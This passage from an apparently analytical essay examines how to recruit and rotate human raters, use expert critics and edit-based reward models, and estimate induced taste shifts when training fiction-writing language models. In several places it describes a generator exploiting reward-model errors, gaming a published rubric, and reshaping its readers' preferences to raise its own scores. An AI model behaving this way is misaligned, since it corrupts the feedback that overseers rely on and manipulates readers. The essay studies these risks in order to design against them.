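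These were repeats of identical tasks, and Chandler and colleagues do not know why the effects shrank, so the result doesn't show that reading one generator's stories changes how people judge its next ones. It still gives a developer reason to rely on records rather than memory, for instance by checking applicants against the platform's accounts and keeping a permanent list of past raters. Crowd-work sites need particular care. *Reducing the number of non-naïve participants in Mechanical Turk samples* (Meyers, Walker and colleagues, 2020) describes Amazon's site as especially prone to repeat participants, and the remedies as costly, slow and of mixed effectiveness.

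Paid applicants have a reason to lie about having seen the generator's work if admitting it would disqualify them. Music Lab let everyone take part and discarded doubtful data afterwards, so participants gained nothing by giving false answers. A developer could do the same by paying exposed applicants for a session and keeping their judgements out of the reward model.

A recognition test might identify exposed raters whom records and questionnaires miss. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine people to tell human-written articles from machine-written ones. The five who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The other four caught 56.7% but also flagged about half of the human articles, so they were close to guessing.

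However, failing such a test doesn't prove that someone is unexposed. The researchers chose the successful group partly for its accuracy. Of ten further recruits who had edited machine-written text, only four passed both qualifying rounds. One person who did little better than chance used chatbots every day, though not for writing. The articles were also non-fiction. A developer should give the test after the judging, because reading the generator's stories in the test would expose the rater.

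### How many stories one person can judge

Suppose each panel has to label 43,827 pairs, the number Fein and colleagues used to train their reward model. At three judgements per pair, that is 131,481 judgements, which would take about 6,600 raters making 20 judgements each.

Music Lab shows that recruitment on this scale is possible. Its first experiment attracted 7,149 people in 69 days, although they came for free music and most played very little of it. By contrast, a rater who judges 20 pairs of LitBench's average length has to read about 22,000 words.

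The limit of 20 may also be too high. A reader of DeepSeek's R1, an early-2025 model, thought about ten samples were enough to recognise its style on sight. If both stories in every pair come from the generator, a rater reaches ten stories after five pairs. The table shows what different limits would require, assuming people read 240 words a minute.

| Pairs per rater | Stories each rater reads | Reading time per rater | Raters per refresh |
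|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 23 minutes | 26,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 46 minutes | 13,100 |
| 20 | 40 | 92 minutes | 6,600 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.8 hours | 2,600 |

The total reading time is about 10,000 hours, whatever the limit on pairs per rater. Jo and Raghavan (2026) paid people an average of $12 an hour to write short stories for *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. At that rate, the reading costs about $120,000 per refresh, before recruitment and fees. That seems manageable for a large developer. The supply of people is the tighter constraint, since four refreshes a year use up 26,000 people if each rates 20 pairs, or 105,000 if each rates five.

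The developer can find a suitable limit by experiment. If the software shuffles the pairs separately for each rater, every pair appears early in some sessions and late in others. A consistent difference between early and late judgements of the same pairs would show that the session was changing people's answers, through tiredness as well as exposure, and the developer could discard the late judgements.

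A developer who only wants to know whether taste has changed needs far fewer people. If 1,100 raters each compare one ornate story with one plain one, the margin of error on the percentage who prefer the ornate story is about 3 points.

### Hiding the source

Telling raters who wrote a passage can change their choice. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They gave 556 people five pairs each and asked which passage better matched the named style. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with accurate labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

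The accurate labels therefore lowered GPT-4's result by 7.5 points, more than the 5-point gap between the invented readers' 45% and an even split. A developer who labelled sources for one cohort but not the next could mistake the labels' effect for a change in taste. The labels should matter less when the generator wrote both stories, because both then have the same label.

Raters will guess whether a model wrote a text even when it isn't labelled. Most participants in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had a view, though not a very confident one, about which of two scientific texts a language model had paraphrased. They generally spoke badly of machine writing but gave the paraphrased texts good ratings overall. A developer therefore can't predict someone's judgements from their stated opinion of AI, and rejecting applicants who dislike AI could bias the panel for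 no benefit. A better approach is to hide the source, ask raters to guess it at the end and then tell them the truth.

### Comparing one cohort with the next

Suppose one cohort prefers ornate stories 45% of the time and the next prefers them 51% of the time. Taste may have changed, or the developer may have recruited a different mix of people. Music Lab's two experiments recruited mainly from the same website within five months, yet women made up 36.4% of participants in the first and 73.9% in the second, probably because the participants came from different parts of the site. If one group of readers chooses ornate stories 55% of the time and everyone else 40%, raising the first group's share from 36.4% to 73.9% would move the overall rate from 45% to 51% even if nobody's taste changed.

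Differences between groups of readers can be large and lasting. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found stable differences in what reader communities value, with ordinary readers mostly in one cluster and writing students spread more evenly. The developer should therefore recruit through the same channels each time, give every cohort some of the same pairs to judge, and weight each cohort to the same mix of ages and reading habits. Weighting corrects only for characteristics the developer has recorded.

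*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google tested whether people learn to ignore advertisements after seeing too many poor ones. The method compares exposed and unexposed people on the same day. One fixed group of users sees a new arrangement of advertisements for months. Each day, the software also picks a new random group from a large pool of users who normally see the old arrangement, and shows them the new one for that day only. Both groups see the same kind of page that day, so a difference in how often they click must come from what they saw before.

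Google had first tried to adjust for seasons and other changes with statistical models, but found it basically impossible. The daily groups made the adjustment unnecessary. Across ten changes to the system, users' willingness to click moved smoothly towards a new level. Most studies took about three months. The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

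A fiction platform could copy this design by withholding the generator's stories from a random set of accounts. Some of these unexposed readers and some regular readers would then judge the same pairs of stories on the same day. If regular readers preferred the ornate story 70% of the time and unexposed readers 52%, literary fashion could not explain the 18-point difference, because it would have reached both groups. The reward model would train on the unexposed readers' answers, which would still reflect any change in the wider culture since the original 45%.

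Random assignment makes the two groups alike, unlike recruiting people who happen to have avoided the generator. But a platform can't stop its readers from finding the generator's stories elsewhere, whereas Google controlled which advertisements appeared on its own pages. Google could also return a user to the pool after one day, since that was short compared with months of ordinary searches. The effect of reading 40 stories in an afternoon may not fade as quickly, so it is safer to retire each rater permanently.

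### What a few exposed raters do to the result

If 45% of unexposed raters and 70% of exposed ones prefer ornate stories, a panel in which a share $c$ has secretly been exposed gives

$$m = 45\%\,(1-c) + 70\%\,c$$

When $c$ is 20%, $m$ is 50%, so plain stories no longer have a majority. When $c$ is 10%, $m$ is 47.5%, and the gap between the two scores shrinks from −0.20 to −0.10. Narrow majorities take the least contamination to erase. If only 30% of unexposed raters had preferred ornate stories, half of the panel would have to be exposed before the majority for plain stories disappeared.

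How well a screen works also depends on who applies. Suppose a screen catches three-quarters of exposed applicants and never rejects anyone else. Exposed people then make up about 8% of the panel if a quarter of applicants have been exposed, 20% if half have, and 43% if three-quarters have. In the last case, the panel prefers ornate stories 56% of the time. As exposure spreads over the years, a developer's panel could gradually become a sample of the generator's own audience, even if the screen still catches the same share of exposed applicants.

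Contamination also restores some of the incentive to shift readers' preferences, which the panel was meant to remove. If 20% of the raters have seen the generator's work, every ten points by which the generator shifts its readers' preferences shifts the panel's average by two points.

If the developer knows what share of raters were exposed, it can recover the original figure: (50% − 0.2 × 70%) ÷ 0.8 = 45%. If it estimated that share at 10%, it would get 48%. The formula also assumes that exposed raters on the panel resemble the generator's other readers. Exposed raters whom the screen missed have probably read less of the generator's work than those it caught. If so, their taste has shifted less and the formula corrects too much.

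### Whether unexposed readers still exist

Many people probably still haven't read much machine-written fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined over 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that more than a third involved fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users dominated these conversations. Much of the fiction is also private, because the person who requests a story is the one who reads it.

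Unexposed readers may become less typical over time. If most keen readers of online fiction have read a popular generator's work, those who haven't will tend to be people who read little, read only printed books or avoid AI on principle. Their judgements would be free of the generator's influence but might be a poor guide to what the intended audience likes.

Someone who has never used one generator may also have learned its habits from another. Russell and colleagues found the name Emily or Sarah in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Screening raters only for use of one company's product would miss this exposure.

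Raters can also be exposed to the generator's habits through other people's writing. Jo and Raghavan had 200 people write short stories, half of them with an AI assistant. The assistant's complete drafts were strikingly alike, often opening with "I woke up". Of the people who had the assistant, 91% asked for at least one complete draft, but they usually edited it. Their finished stories were much more varied than the drafts but, by most measures, less varied than stories by people working alone. Anyone who reads amateur fiction online therefore sees weaker versions of some machine habits, probably without knowing it.

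No questionnaire can screen out diluted exposure, because nearly everybody has some. If such exposure moved every reader's taste a tenth as far as months of direct reading does, the whole panel would prefer ornate stories 47.5% of the time. That is the same error as in a panel with 10% exposed raters, but removing raters can't correct it. Random withholding doesn't solve this, since both groups read the same assisted writing elsewhere. I think a panel can stay unexposed to one generator's stories for a long time, but to the habits of language models in general for a few years at best.

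### The hundredth use of a device

Unlike regular readers, a fresh rater also has no memory of the generator's other stories. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses a criticism of AI fiction by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who borrowed the term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that impresses the reader at once. Examples from R1's stories include laughter that pools on floorboards like amber and a shadow that coils under a table like a snake. Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, catalogued the habits behind such phrases. Many join something abstract to something physical, and many draw on the same 20 or 30 stock images, such as echoes, whispers and rivers.

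Alexander suspects that developers trained these models on the ratings of people with little experience judging fiction. Tricks of this kind are easy for a model to learn and work well on such raters, but they grate on anyone who sees them every few sentences. This is a critic's explanation rather than an experimental result, but it fits the preference for kitschy machine-written stories described earlier. It also fits the finding in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) that general readers preferred the writing quality of prompted AI text to that of human authors, while readers with graduate training in writing did not.

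Rotation makes the problem permanent, because each new cohort has seen none of the generator's work. In the earlier example, readers enjoy ten twists and dislike every one after that. Suppose that one story in each pair has a twist. If a low limit keeps raters unexposed by letting each judge only ten pairs, they will prefer the twist every time, however many years the panel runs, because none of them will see enough twists to tire of them. Raters who judge 20 pairs will prefer the twist in the first ten and reject it in the last ten.

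Russell and colleagues' results show that experience with language models greatly changes what people notice. Frequent users recognised particular words that the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the others treated any fancy word as a sign of a machine. The frequent users also complained that machine-written articles were safe and unsurprising. They were trying to identify the author, though, and the researchers didn't ask how much they had enjoyed the articles.

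Alexander doubts that connoisseurs get more pleasure from art than other people do. He also asks why artists should give up everything that pleases an audience easily, and he doesn't conclude that newcomers are wrong. Someone who reads one machine-written story a year loses nothing if its best image has appeared in many others. But if heavy users read most AI fiction, as the ChatGPT conversations suggest, a panel of newcomers represents the people who read the least of it.

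### Judging stories in batches

A developer can show new raters several stories at once so that they see some of the repetition. A rater might read ten stories from one version of the generator and ten from another, then say which set they would rather read more of.

Ten stories are enough to reveal a very common device. One that appears in 63% of stories, as the two names did in GPT-4o's articles, will almost certainly appear more than once in a batch of ten. A device that appears in 5% of stories will appear at least twice in only 9% of batches, although someone who reads 200 stories will see it about ten times. A generator trained on batches of ten could therefore learn to avoid repeating a device within a batch while still using it often enough for a regular reader to notice.

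Raters may also overlook repetition within a batch. In Russell and colleagues' study, five frequent users read 60 articles, 30 of them by GPT-4o, and only one mentioned the recurring names. The others may have noticed the names but not thought them worth reporting, or a repeated name in a news article may bother nobody.

Batches also take a lot of raters' time. Reading two sets of ten stories takes about 46 minutes and produces one judgement, while comparing the stories in ten separate pairs would produce ten. Collecting 131,481 judgements this way would take about 100,000 hours, and it would take 131,481 people if each rater retired after one comparison. Testing a new release with 1,100 people would take only about 840 hours, so batches are better suited to occasional checks than to supplying training labels.

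A verdict on a whole batch also doesn't identify which stories were at fault. One remedy is to reward each story partly for how much it differs from the others. Jo and Raghavan tried this with human writers, offering some a bonus for originality relative to their peers and others a bonus for technical quality. In a study of 400 people, the originality bonus led to more varied product pitches among those using AI. The smaller study of short stories found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The more original work scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

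The developer could also divide the questions between two groups. Regular readers can list the devices they keep seeing, much as a language model did for Baldo and colleagues. The developer can check by counting whether each device recurs, so the readers' altered taste matters less. Fresh raters can then judge batches in which the developer has deliberately repeated one of those devices. Their answers would show how quickly people tire of it over ten or twenty stories, and the developer would have to extrapolate from there to the hundredth.

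## Panels of expert critics

Critics, editors and writing teachers have read far more fiction than a fresh rater, so they may already be tired of a device that is new to the rater, and could object to it after a single story. But they are not unexposed judges, because critics read for a living and many now read a lot of machine-written text. If their judgement stays stable, it must be because of their training.

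### From verdicts to rewards

The simplest method is to have critics choose the better of two stories, as other raters do, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to their choices. The main difference is that critics cost more. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon paid writers from MFA programmes (American graduate degrees in creative writing) $75 for ten comparisons. At that rate, the 131,481 judgements in the earlier calculation for a rotating panel would cost about $986,000, compared with about $120,000 for ordinary raters' reading time.

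With a rubric, critics mark each story on several qualities, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide which story wins, even if the critics' marks stay the same. Suppose an ornate story gets 9 for voice and 5 for clarity, and a plain one gets 6 and 8. Equal weights give a tie at 7. If voice counts for 70%, the ornate story wins by 7.8 to 6.6, and if clarity counts for 70%, the plain one wins by 7.4 to 6.2.

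Critics also use scales differently. In one group of professional writers marking machine-written paragraphs out of ten, one writer's median mark was 7 and another's was 2. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each judge's average from their marks and dividing the result by the spread of those marks. But if a developer makes this correction separately for each release, the panel's average score will stay the same even if the panel found all of this year's stories worse than last year's.

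Critics can also repair a text, and the repaired version then counts as the preferred one. Because the two versions share most of their words, a reward model can learn which changes mattered. This is harder with two unrelated stories, which may differ in everything and may both be bad.

### The LAMP corpus

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) used edits to build LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). They took published paragraphs, about three-quarters of them fiction from *The New Yorker*, and had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction. They then had three language models write new paragraphs from these instructions and told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

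In a pilot, eight writers edited 200 of these paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers merged their 50 labels into seven: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers then used those labels to edit 1,057 paragraphs, making about eight changes to each. The version of LAMP later used to train reward models has 1,282 pairs. Editors earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. At that rate, 1,282 edits cost about $5,100.

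Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the changes and clichés for 17%, and the three models had similar faults in similar proportions. The list of faults also reflects a taste, since it has a label for too much ornament but none for too little. A reward model trained on LAMP would therefore probably favor plain stories, as 55% of the invented readers do. That preference may be right, but the list partly determined it before any editing began.

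To test whether editing improved the text, twelve of the writers ranked three unlabelled versions of a paragraph: the machine's draft, a writer's edit and a language model's edit. They ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the draft last 60% of the time. Nobody ranked a paragraph they had edited themselves, but all the judges were LAMP editors, so the result shows that members of this group approve of one another's work.

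### Reward models trained on the edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRMs) on 1,000 of the LAMP pairs. The most accurate one overall adapts ModernBERT-Large, a fairly small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. They trained it jointly to pick the edited version of a paragraph when given both, and to predict the editor's normalised mark $q$ out of ten when given only one. For the second task, training reduced the squared error $(s-q)^2$, where $s$ is the model's score.

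They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five sources. The last column shows Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They used it as a judge by treating the more human-looking text as the better one.

| Test set | What people compared | Pairs | WQRM | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI texts | 1,120 | 99.8% | 7.5% | 100.0% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and AI stories | 144 | 80.6% | 56.2% | 72.6% |
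| LAMP test set | AI drafts and edited versions | 1,206 | 72.6% | 37.8% | 56.5% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 300 | 67.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts, judged by a crowd | 1,959 | 51.0% | 55.4% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3% | 40.9% | 65.0% |

The headline figure of 74.3% weights each set equally, and it falls to 70.0% when each comparison has equal weight. The near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror is weak evidence of literary judgement, because a detector that does not measure quality scores 100% there. Training compares a generator's drafts only with each other, so the 72.6% on LAMP is more relevant.

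The WQRM predicted the crowd's judgements no better than chance. Crowd votes are noisy, and people who compare chatbot answers may care about things other than prose. Even so, a developer who trains on this model shouldn't expect it to provide any information about what the general public prefers.

Nine MFA-trained writers then tested the WQRM on new text. For each of 100 drafts, a language model produced 20 edited versions, and the researchers discarded any that the WQRM scored below the draft. The writers ranked the draft, a random surviving edit and the edit the WQRM scored highest. Their average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, respectively. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts 55% of the time when their WQRM scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points.

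Choosing the best of 20 is weak optimisation, at most about 2 nats. Nobody in this study trained a generator hard against the WQRM, the way Baldo and colleagues did with the LitBench model. A reward model trained on experts' edits has errors too, and a generator trained hard against it would presumably learn to exploit them.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* also reports an experiment that scored paragraphs by their writers' reputation, without having critics judge each one. The original model had been trained only on machine drafts and their repairs, so the researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and scored them all 10. They also added 80 paragraphs that MFA students had published in prestigious magazines and scored each 7.5, halfway between average and best. The retrained model gave the award-winning authors in a wider set of 50 a median score of 8.9, and gave language models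 working from short prompts medians between 4.8 and 6.6. Those authors may well write better than the models, but this method gives even a prizewinner's dull paragraphs a perfect score and leaves out brilliant work from obscure magazines.

### How far experts agree

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, published by James Kaufman and colleagues in 2008, compared how 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the creativity of 205 poems. The non-experts were inconsistent with one another, and their ratings did not match the experts'.

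Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found a similar split in prose. They asked 28 MFA-trained writers and three language models to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Those writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human passages with machine ones, without knowing which was which. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and used these models to produce the machine passages.

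| Machine passages | Readers | Chose the machine's passage as better written | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | MFA-trained | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted models | General | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned models | MFA-trained | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned models | General | 70% | 0.12 |

The κ statistic is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The percentages for prompted models come from the published odds ratios. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* describes a ratio of 0.13 as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing, but its ratios are the squares of the ordinary odds. The experts' ratio after fine-tuning is 1.87, and its square root, 1.37, gives the 58% that the study reports. Converting 0.13 the same way shows that experts chose the human passage over a prompted model's about 73% of the time,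 which is less than three times as often as they chose the model's.

The experts and the general readers still differ by 1.32 points on the Bradley–Terry scale over prompted models. In the running example, months of exposure shifted the target by 1.05 points for the invented readers, so a developer who switched from one group to the other would change it by more than that.

Higher agreement does make experts more efficient, though a developer can get much the same steadiness from a larger crowd. If κ roughly measures how well one judge's verdict predicts another's, the reliability of an average over $k$ judges is

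$$\frac{k\kappa}{1+(k-1)\kappa}$$

Each comparison with a prompted model had three expert judges and 19 general readers. The formula gives 0.68 for the experts and 0.62 for the general readers. The experts cost $22.50 per comparison. At $15 an hour and normal reading speed, the general readers would cost about $18, plus pay for the time they spent explaining their choices. So a developer who hires experts mainly gets judgments that reflect a different taste, and the measurement is only slightly more reliable.

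Experts also agree less when the task is finer. Three LAMP editors separately marked faults in the same 50 paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the passages they marked overlapped at 0.57, but only at 0.23 when the labels also had to match. For example, one editor labeled a fault as cliché where another labeled it as redundant exposition. When writers ranked the three versions of each paragraph, their agreement was 0.505 on Kendall's W, which also runs from 0 to 1. Three people ranking at random would average about 0.33.

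None of these studies asked the same experts again a year later. The best evidence that expert taste lasts is indirect. It comes from Underwood and Sellers's analysis of a century of poetry reviews, and those reviewers had no machine-written poems to react to.

### What critics have already read

Every LAMP editor worked on at least 23 machine-written paragraphs, and the busiest worked on 125. If ten samples are enough to learn to recognize a model's style, as one reader of R1 thought, the whole panel was familiar with machine prose before the end of its first batch. Labelling on a larger scale would expose critics to even more of it. If a panel of 28 did all the reading for one refresh, each critic would spend about 360 hours reading the generator's stories, or nine weeks of full-time work.

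Exposure to a generator's habits could make critics more tolerant of them or less. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the machine-written paragraphs in LAMP, so someone who edited 125 of them probably saw it around 19 times. There is nothing wrong with the word, but an editor who has come to dislike it because of those paragraphs, and now cuts it from a human author's story too, has undergone an induced preference shift. Developers usually worry about a shift in the other direction, towards greater tolerance.

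The comparison of prompted and fine-tuned models suggests that experts were objecting mostly to particular habits, which a developer can train away. MFA-trained readers chose passages less often when Pangram rated them as more machine-like, and clichés explained part of the effect. General readers showed no such aversion. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and once those signs were gone, the experts preferred the machine's passages too. The result gives no reason to think that critics would notice a generator gradually changing their taste by means they could not name.

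Two literary prizes faced disputes in 2026 over the same signs of AI writing. In May, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize named "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, as its Caribbean winner, and readers online said its style showed that AI had written it. The Associated Press report by Gibbs and Coto (2026), *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize*, says the story's publisher responded by asking the chatbot Claude whether AI had written it. Nazir denied using AI. According to Lovelace, in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence*, the Commonwealth Foundation said that all five regional winners had personally stated that they used no AI. The foundation examined drafts, notes and timestamped documents, concluded that AI had not been used, and gave Nazir the overall prize in July. Repeating Islands' *Jamir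 Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) quotes the chair of the judges calling the story original and "poetic". Nazir said he had written six or seven drafts, often by dictating to his phone.

In October, *The Atlantic* reported that the AI detector Pangram had classified nearly all of the Caine Prize winner, "The Blue Fighter", as AI-generated. The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) quotes its author, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza, as saying "I wrote The Blue Fighter". In Mutsaka's Associated Press report, *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), he said that the story drew on his family's life and that such technology was biased against African writers. He kept the award after the prize's review found "no evidence" that he had used generative AI, according to Brittle Paper's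 *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026).

So neither case shows that expert judges rewarded a machine. Nazir's case shows that experienced readers can take the same prose as poetry or as a sign of machine writing. A panel that has learned to penalise such signs would also mark down human writers whose prose shares them, and it might make this mistake more often with some groups of writers than with others. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, argues that detectors are biased against people who write "non-standard" English. Pangram misclassified no human passages in the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, but their writers all lived in the United States and came from its leading writing programmes.

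### The charge of elitism

Suppose a fiction platform's subscribers enjoy its stories, and the developer replaces their judgments with those of a few dozen people who have graduate degrees in writing. The subscribers weren't being harmed or deceived, yet they lose stories they liked, and the only reason they are given is that better-educated people like something else. Their taste may then drift towards the critics', as the invented readers' taste drifted towards plain prose. The panel was meant to stop a machine from reshaping the public's taste, but it would instead use the machine to spread the taste of a small class, on a larger scale than any school or magazine ever has.

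Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller provide some of the best evidence for this objection in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*. They took ten stories of about 500 words that a jury had chosen as winners of a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to its premise and wrote a new one from the premise alone. In 505 comparisons, 101 people voted for the story they enjoyed more, and 67% of the votes went to GPT-4o's. In a *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, a smaller majority, 54% of more than 86,000 readers, preferred the AI passages.

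Participants also said which story was kitschier, and their answers depended on what they meant by the word. In a pilot with 60 people, the votes split almost evenly, with 50.7% calling the machine's story kitschier. The free-text answers revealed four different ideas of kitsch. In the main study, each person first chose one of the four definitions and then applied it:

| Definition of kitsch | People | Called the machine's story kitschier |
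|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% |

In each group, about 60% to 72% of votes favoured the machine's story for enjoyment, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. People who thought kitsch meant bad art mostly used the word for whichever story they liked less. They enjoyed the machine's story more 91% of the time when they called the human story kitschier, but only 29% of the time when they called the machine's kitschier.

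The study used only ten pairs of very short stories, and critics might still prove worth paying by the hundredth pair. But a developer who wants to overrule two-thirds of the votes should bear the burden of proof.

### Hume's critics and Bourdieu's

David Hume argued in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that people's feelings about art differ but that some people are better placed to judge it. A good critic has sound sense and a fine perception of detail, has practised on many works, can compare them, and is free of prejudice. The joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. Hume therefore counted exposure to a great deal of writing as a qualification, whereas the reason for rotating a panel is that exposure to the generator is thought to compromise a critic's judgement.

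Hume used a story from *Don Quixote* to show that fine perception is real. Two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, they find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Good editing can work the same way. An editor marks a phrase that other readers had not noticed, and once those readers look for it, they find it in every second paragraph.

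The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had a less flattering explanation for why critics agree. In *Distinction* (1979), he used 1960s surveys of more than a thousand people in France and found that taste in music and art closely followed education and social background. He argued that educated people show their position by rejecting whatever is easy to enjoy. If he is right, critics agree because they had the same schooling, and a κ of 0.67 reflects how thoroughly that schooling shaped their taste.

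The backgrounds of the critics used for these reward models make Bourdieu's account hard to dismiss. All 18 LAMP editors had an MFA-type degree or were studying for one, and all were between 26 and 35. Five of them, aged 28 to 31, did 57% of the editing. Hume conceded that a reader might favour Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and thought such differences blameless. A reward model trained on LAMP learns a fixed set of preferences from people at one stage of life. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited their 28 experts only from US residents, because their university's payment system could not pay anyone without an American tax number.

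Literary prizes draw on a wider pool, but the famous judges see only part of it. In Lit Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now*, a former regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize explains that professional readers cut the entries to about 200 before the judging panel starts. With 7,806 entries in 2026, those readers would have eliminated about 97%. A developer who uses a reward model to pick which stories critics see gives the model the same power to eliminate work before the critics read it.

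The blind comparisons are some evidence against the crudest version of Bourdieu's theory, in which critics reject whatever the public likes. Fine-tuning made the models' passages more popular with both general readers and experts. But the models had learned to imitate authors already endorsed by prizes and universities, so the experts may have been recognising what their education had taught them to admire.

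A longer experiment could better distinguish the two accounts. Critics would mark faults in a generator's early stories, and untrained readers would then read a few hundred more. If these readers gradually came to object to the same passages, the critics had found real faults. If only people with the critics' education ever objected, the objections would look more like a product of social class. None of the studies described here ran long enough to tell.

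### Wider panels, written criteria and vetoes

Choosing experts from varied backgrounds, the obvious reply to the charge of elitism, doesn't guarantee varied tastes. The 28 experts came from several ethnic groups and 65% did not identify as cisgender men, yet they agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, perhaps because their training was so similar. A developer who wants different tastes has to recruit for them directly, for instance by adding romance editors, fan-fiction moderators and librarians.

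Averaging the votes of a mixed panel creates another problem, because the result depends on the panel's makeup. If MFA-trained readers choose a prompted model's passage 27% of the time and general readers choose it 57% of the time, the panel as a whole prefers the human passage when at least about a quarter of its members have an MFA, and the model's passage otherwise. No fact about literature determines what that share should be. Training separate reward models for separate communities avoids the averaging, but someone must still decide which readers get which model.

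Published criteria at least let readers see what the panel rewards and argue with it. Criteria need definitions as well as names, since a rubric that deducted marks for "kitsch" would mostly lower the scores of the machine's stories under one definition and the human ones under another. People in that study chose their own definitions, so some of the difference may come from who chose what. Agreement on LAMP's labels was low even though the critics had the same list and the same training, and they often gave different reasons for changing the same words. A generator can also learn to satisfy a published rubric without writing well, as the purple prose in the POLARIS experiment showed.

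A veto requires less of critics, who can block a story but can't raise its score. Readers' preferences then rank the remaining stories. This answers much of the charge of elitism, because critics can no longer promote work that nobody enjoys. A veto also suits critics' strengths, since the LAMP editors agreed much better on where a passage had gone wrong than on why.

The number of critics needed for a veto strongly affects how many acceptable stories a panel rejects. Suppose each of five critics independently objects to one acceptable story in five. If one objection is enough to block a story, the panel rejects 67% of acceptable stories, but if three are required, it rejects only 6%. In practice, critics with similar training would object to the same unfamiliar stories, so the panel would reject more than 6% of those. Asking critics for written reasons would help a developer see whether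 they keep blocking a particular kind of writer or subject.

Critics can't read every story that a generator produces in training, so a developer would have to train a second model to predict their vetoes, and the generator could exploit that model's errors too. A veto also does little to stop the generator from changing its audience's taste. Three out of five critics would not block a story for ornate prose, so if the generator's own audience ranks the surviving stories, the generator still gains by making that audience fonder of ornate prose. The veto protects the standard of taste only if people whom the generator has not reached, such as fresh raters, do the ranking. Their rankings would reflect current preferences, while the critics would remember how often a device has been used before.

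## Penalising the estimated change in taste

If fresh raters or expert panels do the judging, the generator's own readers no longer judge its stories. A developer who wants to keep those readers as judges can estimate how much the generator has changed their taste and penalise the generator for that change. But nobody can observe what the same readers would have liked if they had never read its stories, so the estimate has to come from a model of how people's tastes change.

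*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), describes a way to do this. It came out two years before the dynamic-reward paper that Bob and Derek come from. The method is for recommenders, which pick from existing works, and they tested it only on simulated people.

### Learning how taste moves

The method starts from a log of what the system offered each person at each step and what they picked. The log doesn't record taste, so the developer has to assume a rule that links taste to picks. Carroll and colleagues describe a person's taste $u_t$ and a work $x$ as lists of numbers, and measure how well the two match by the product $x \cdot u_t$. They then assume

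$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t)\;\propto\;P(s_t = x)\,e^{\beta\,x\cdot u_t}$$

Here $P(s_t = x)$ is $x$'s share of the selection on offer, and $\beta$ measures how consistently people pick what suits them. This is the many-item Bradley–Terry rule, adjusted for what was available.

The rest of the method has four steps:

1. The developer trains a neural network on the logs. It reads a person's history and outputs probabilities for their present taste. The choice rule converts these into a prediction of the next pick, and training improves that prediction. To predict well, the network has to learn how taste responds to what people see.
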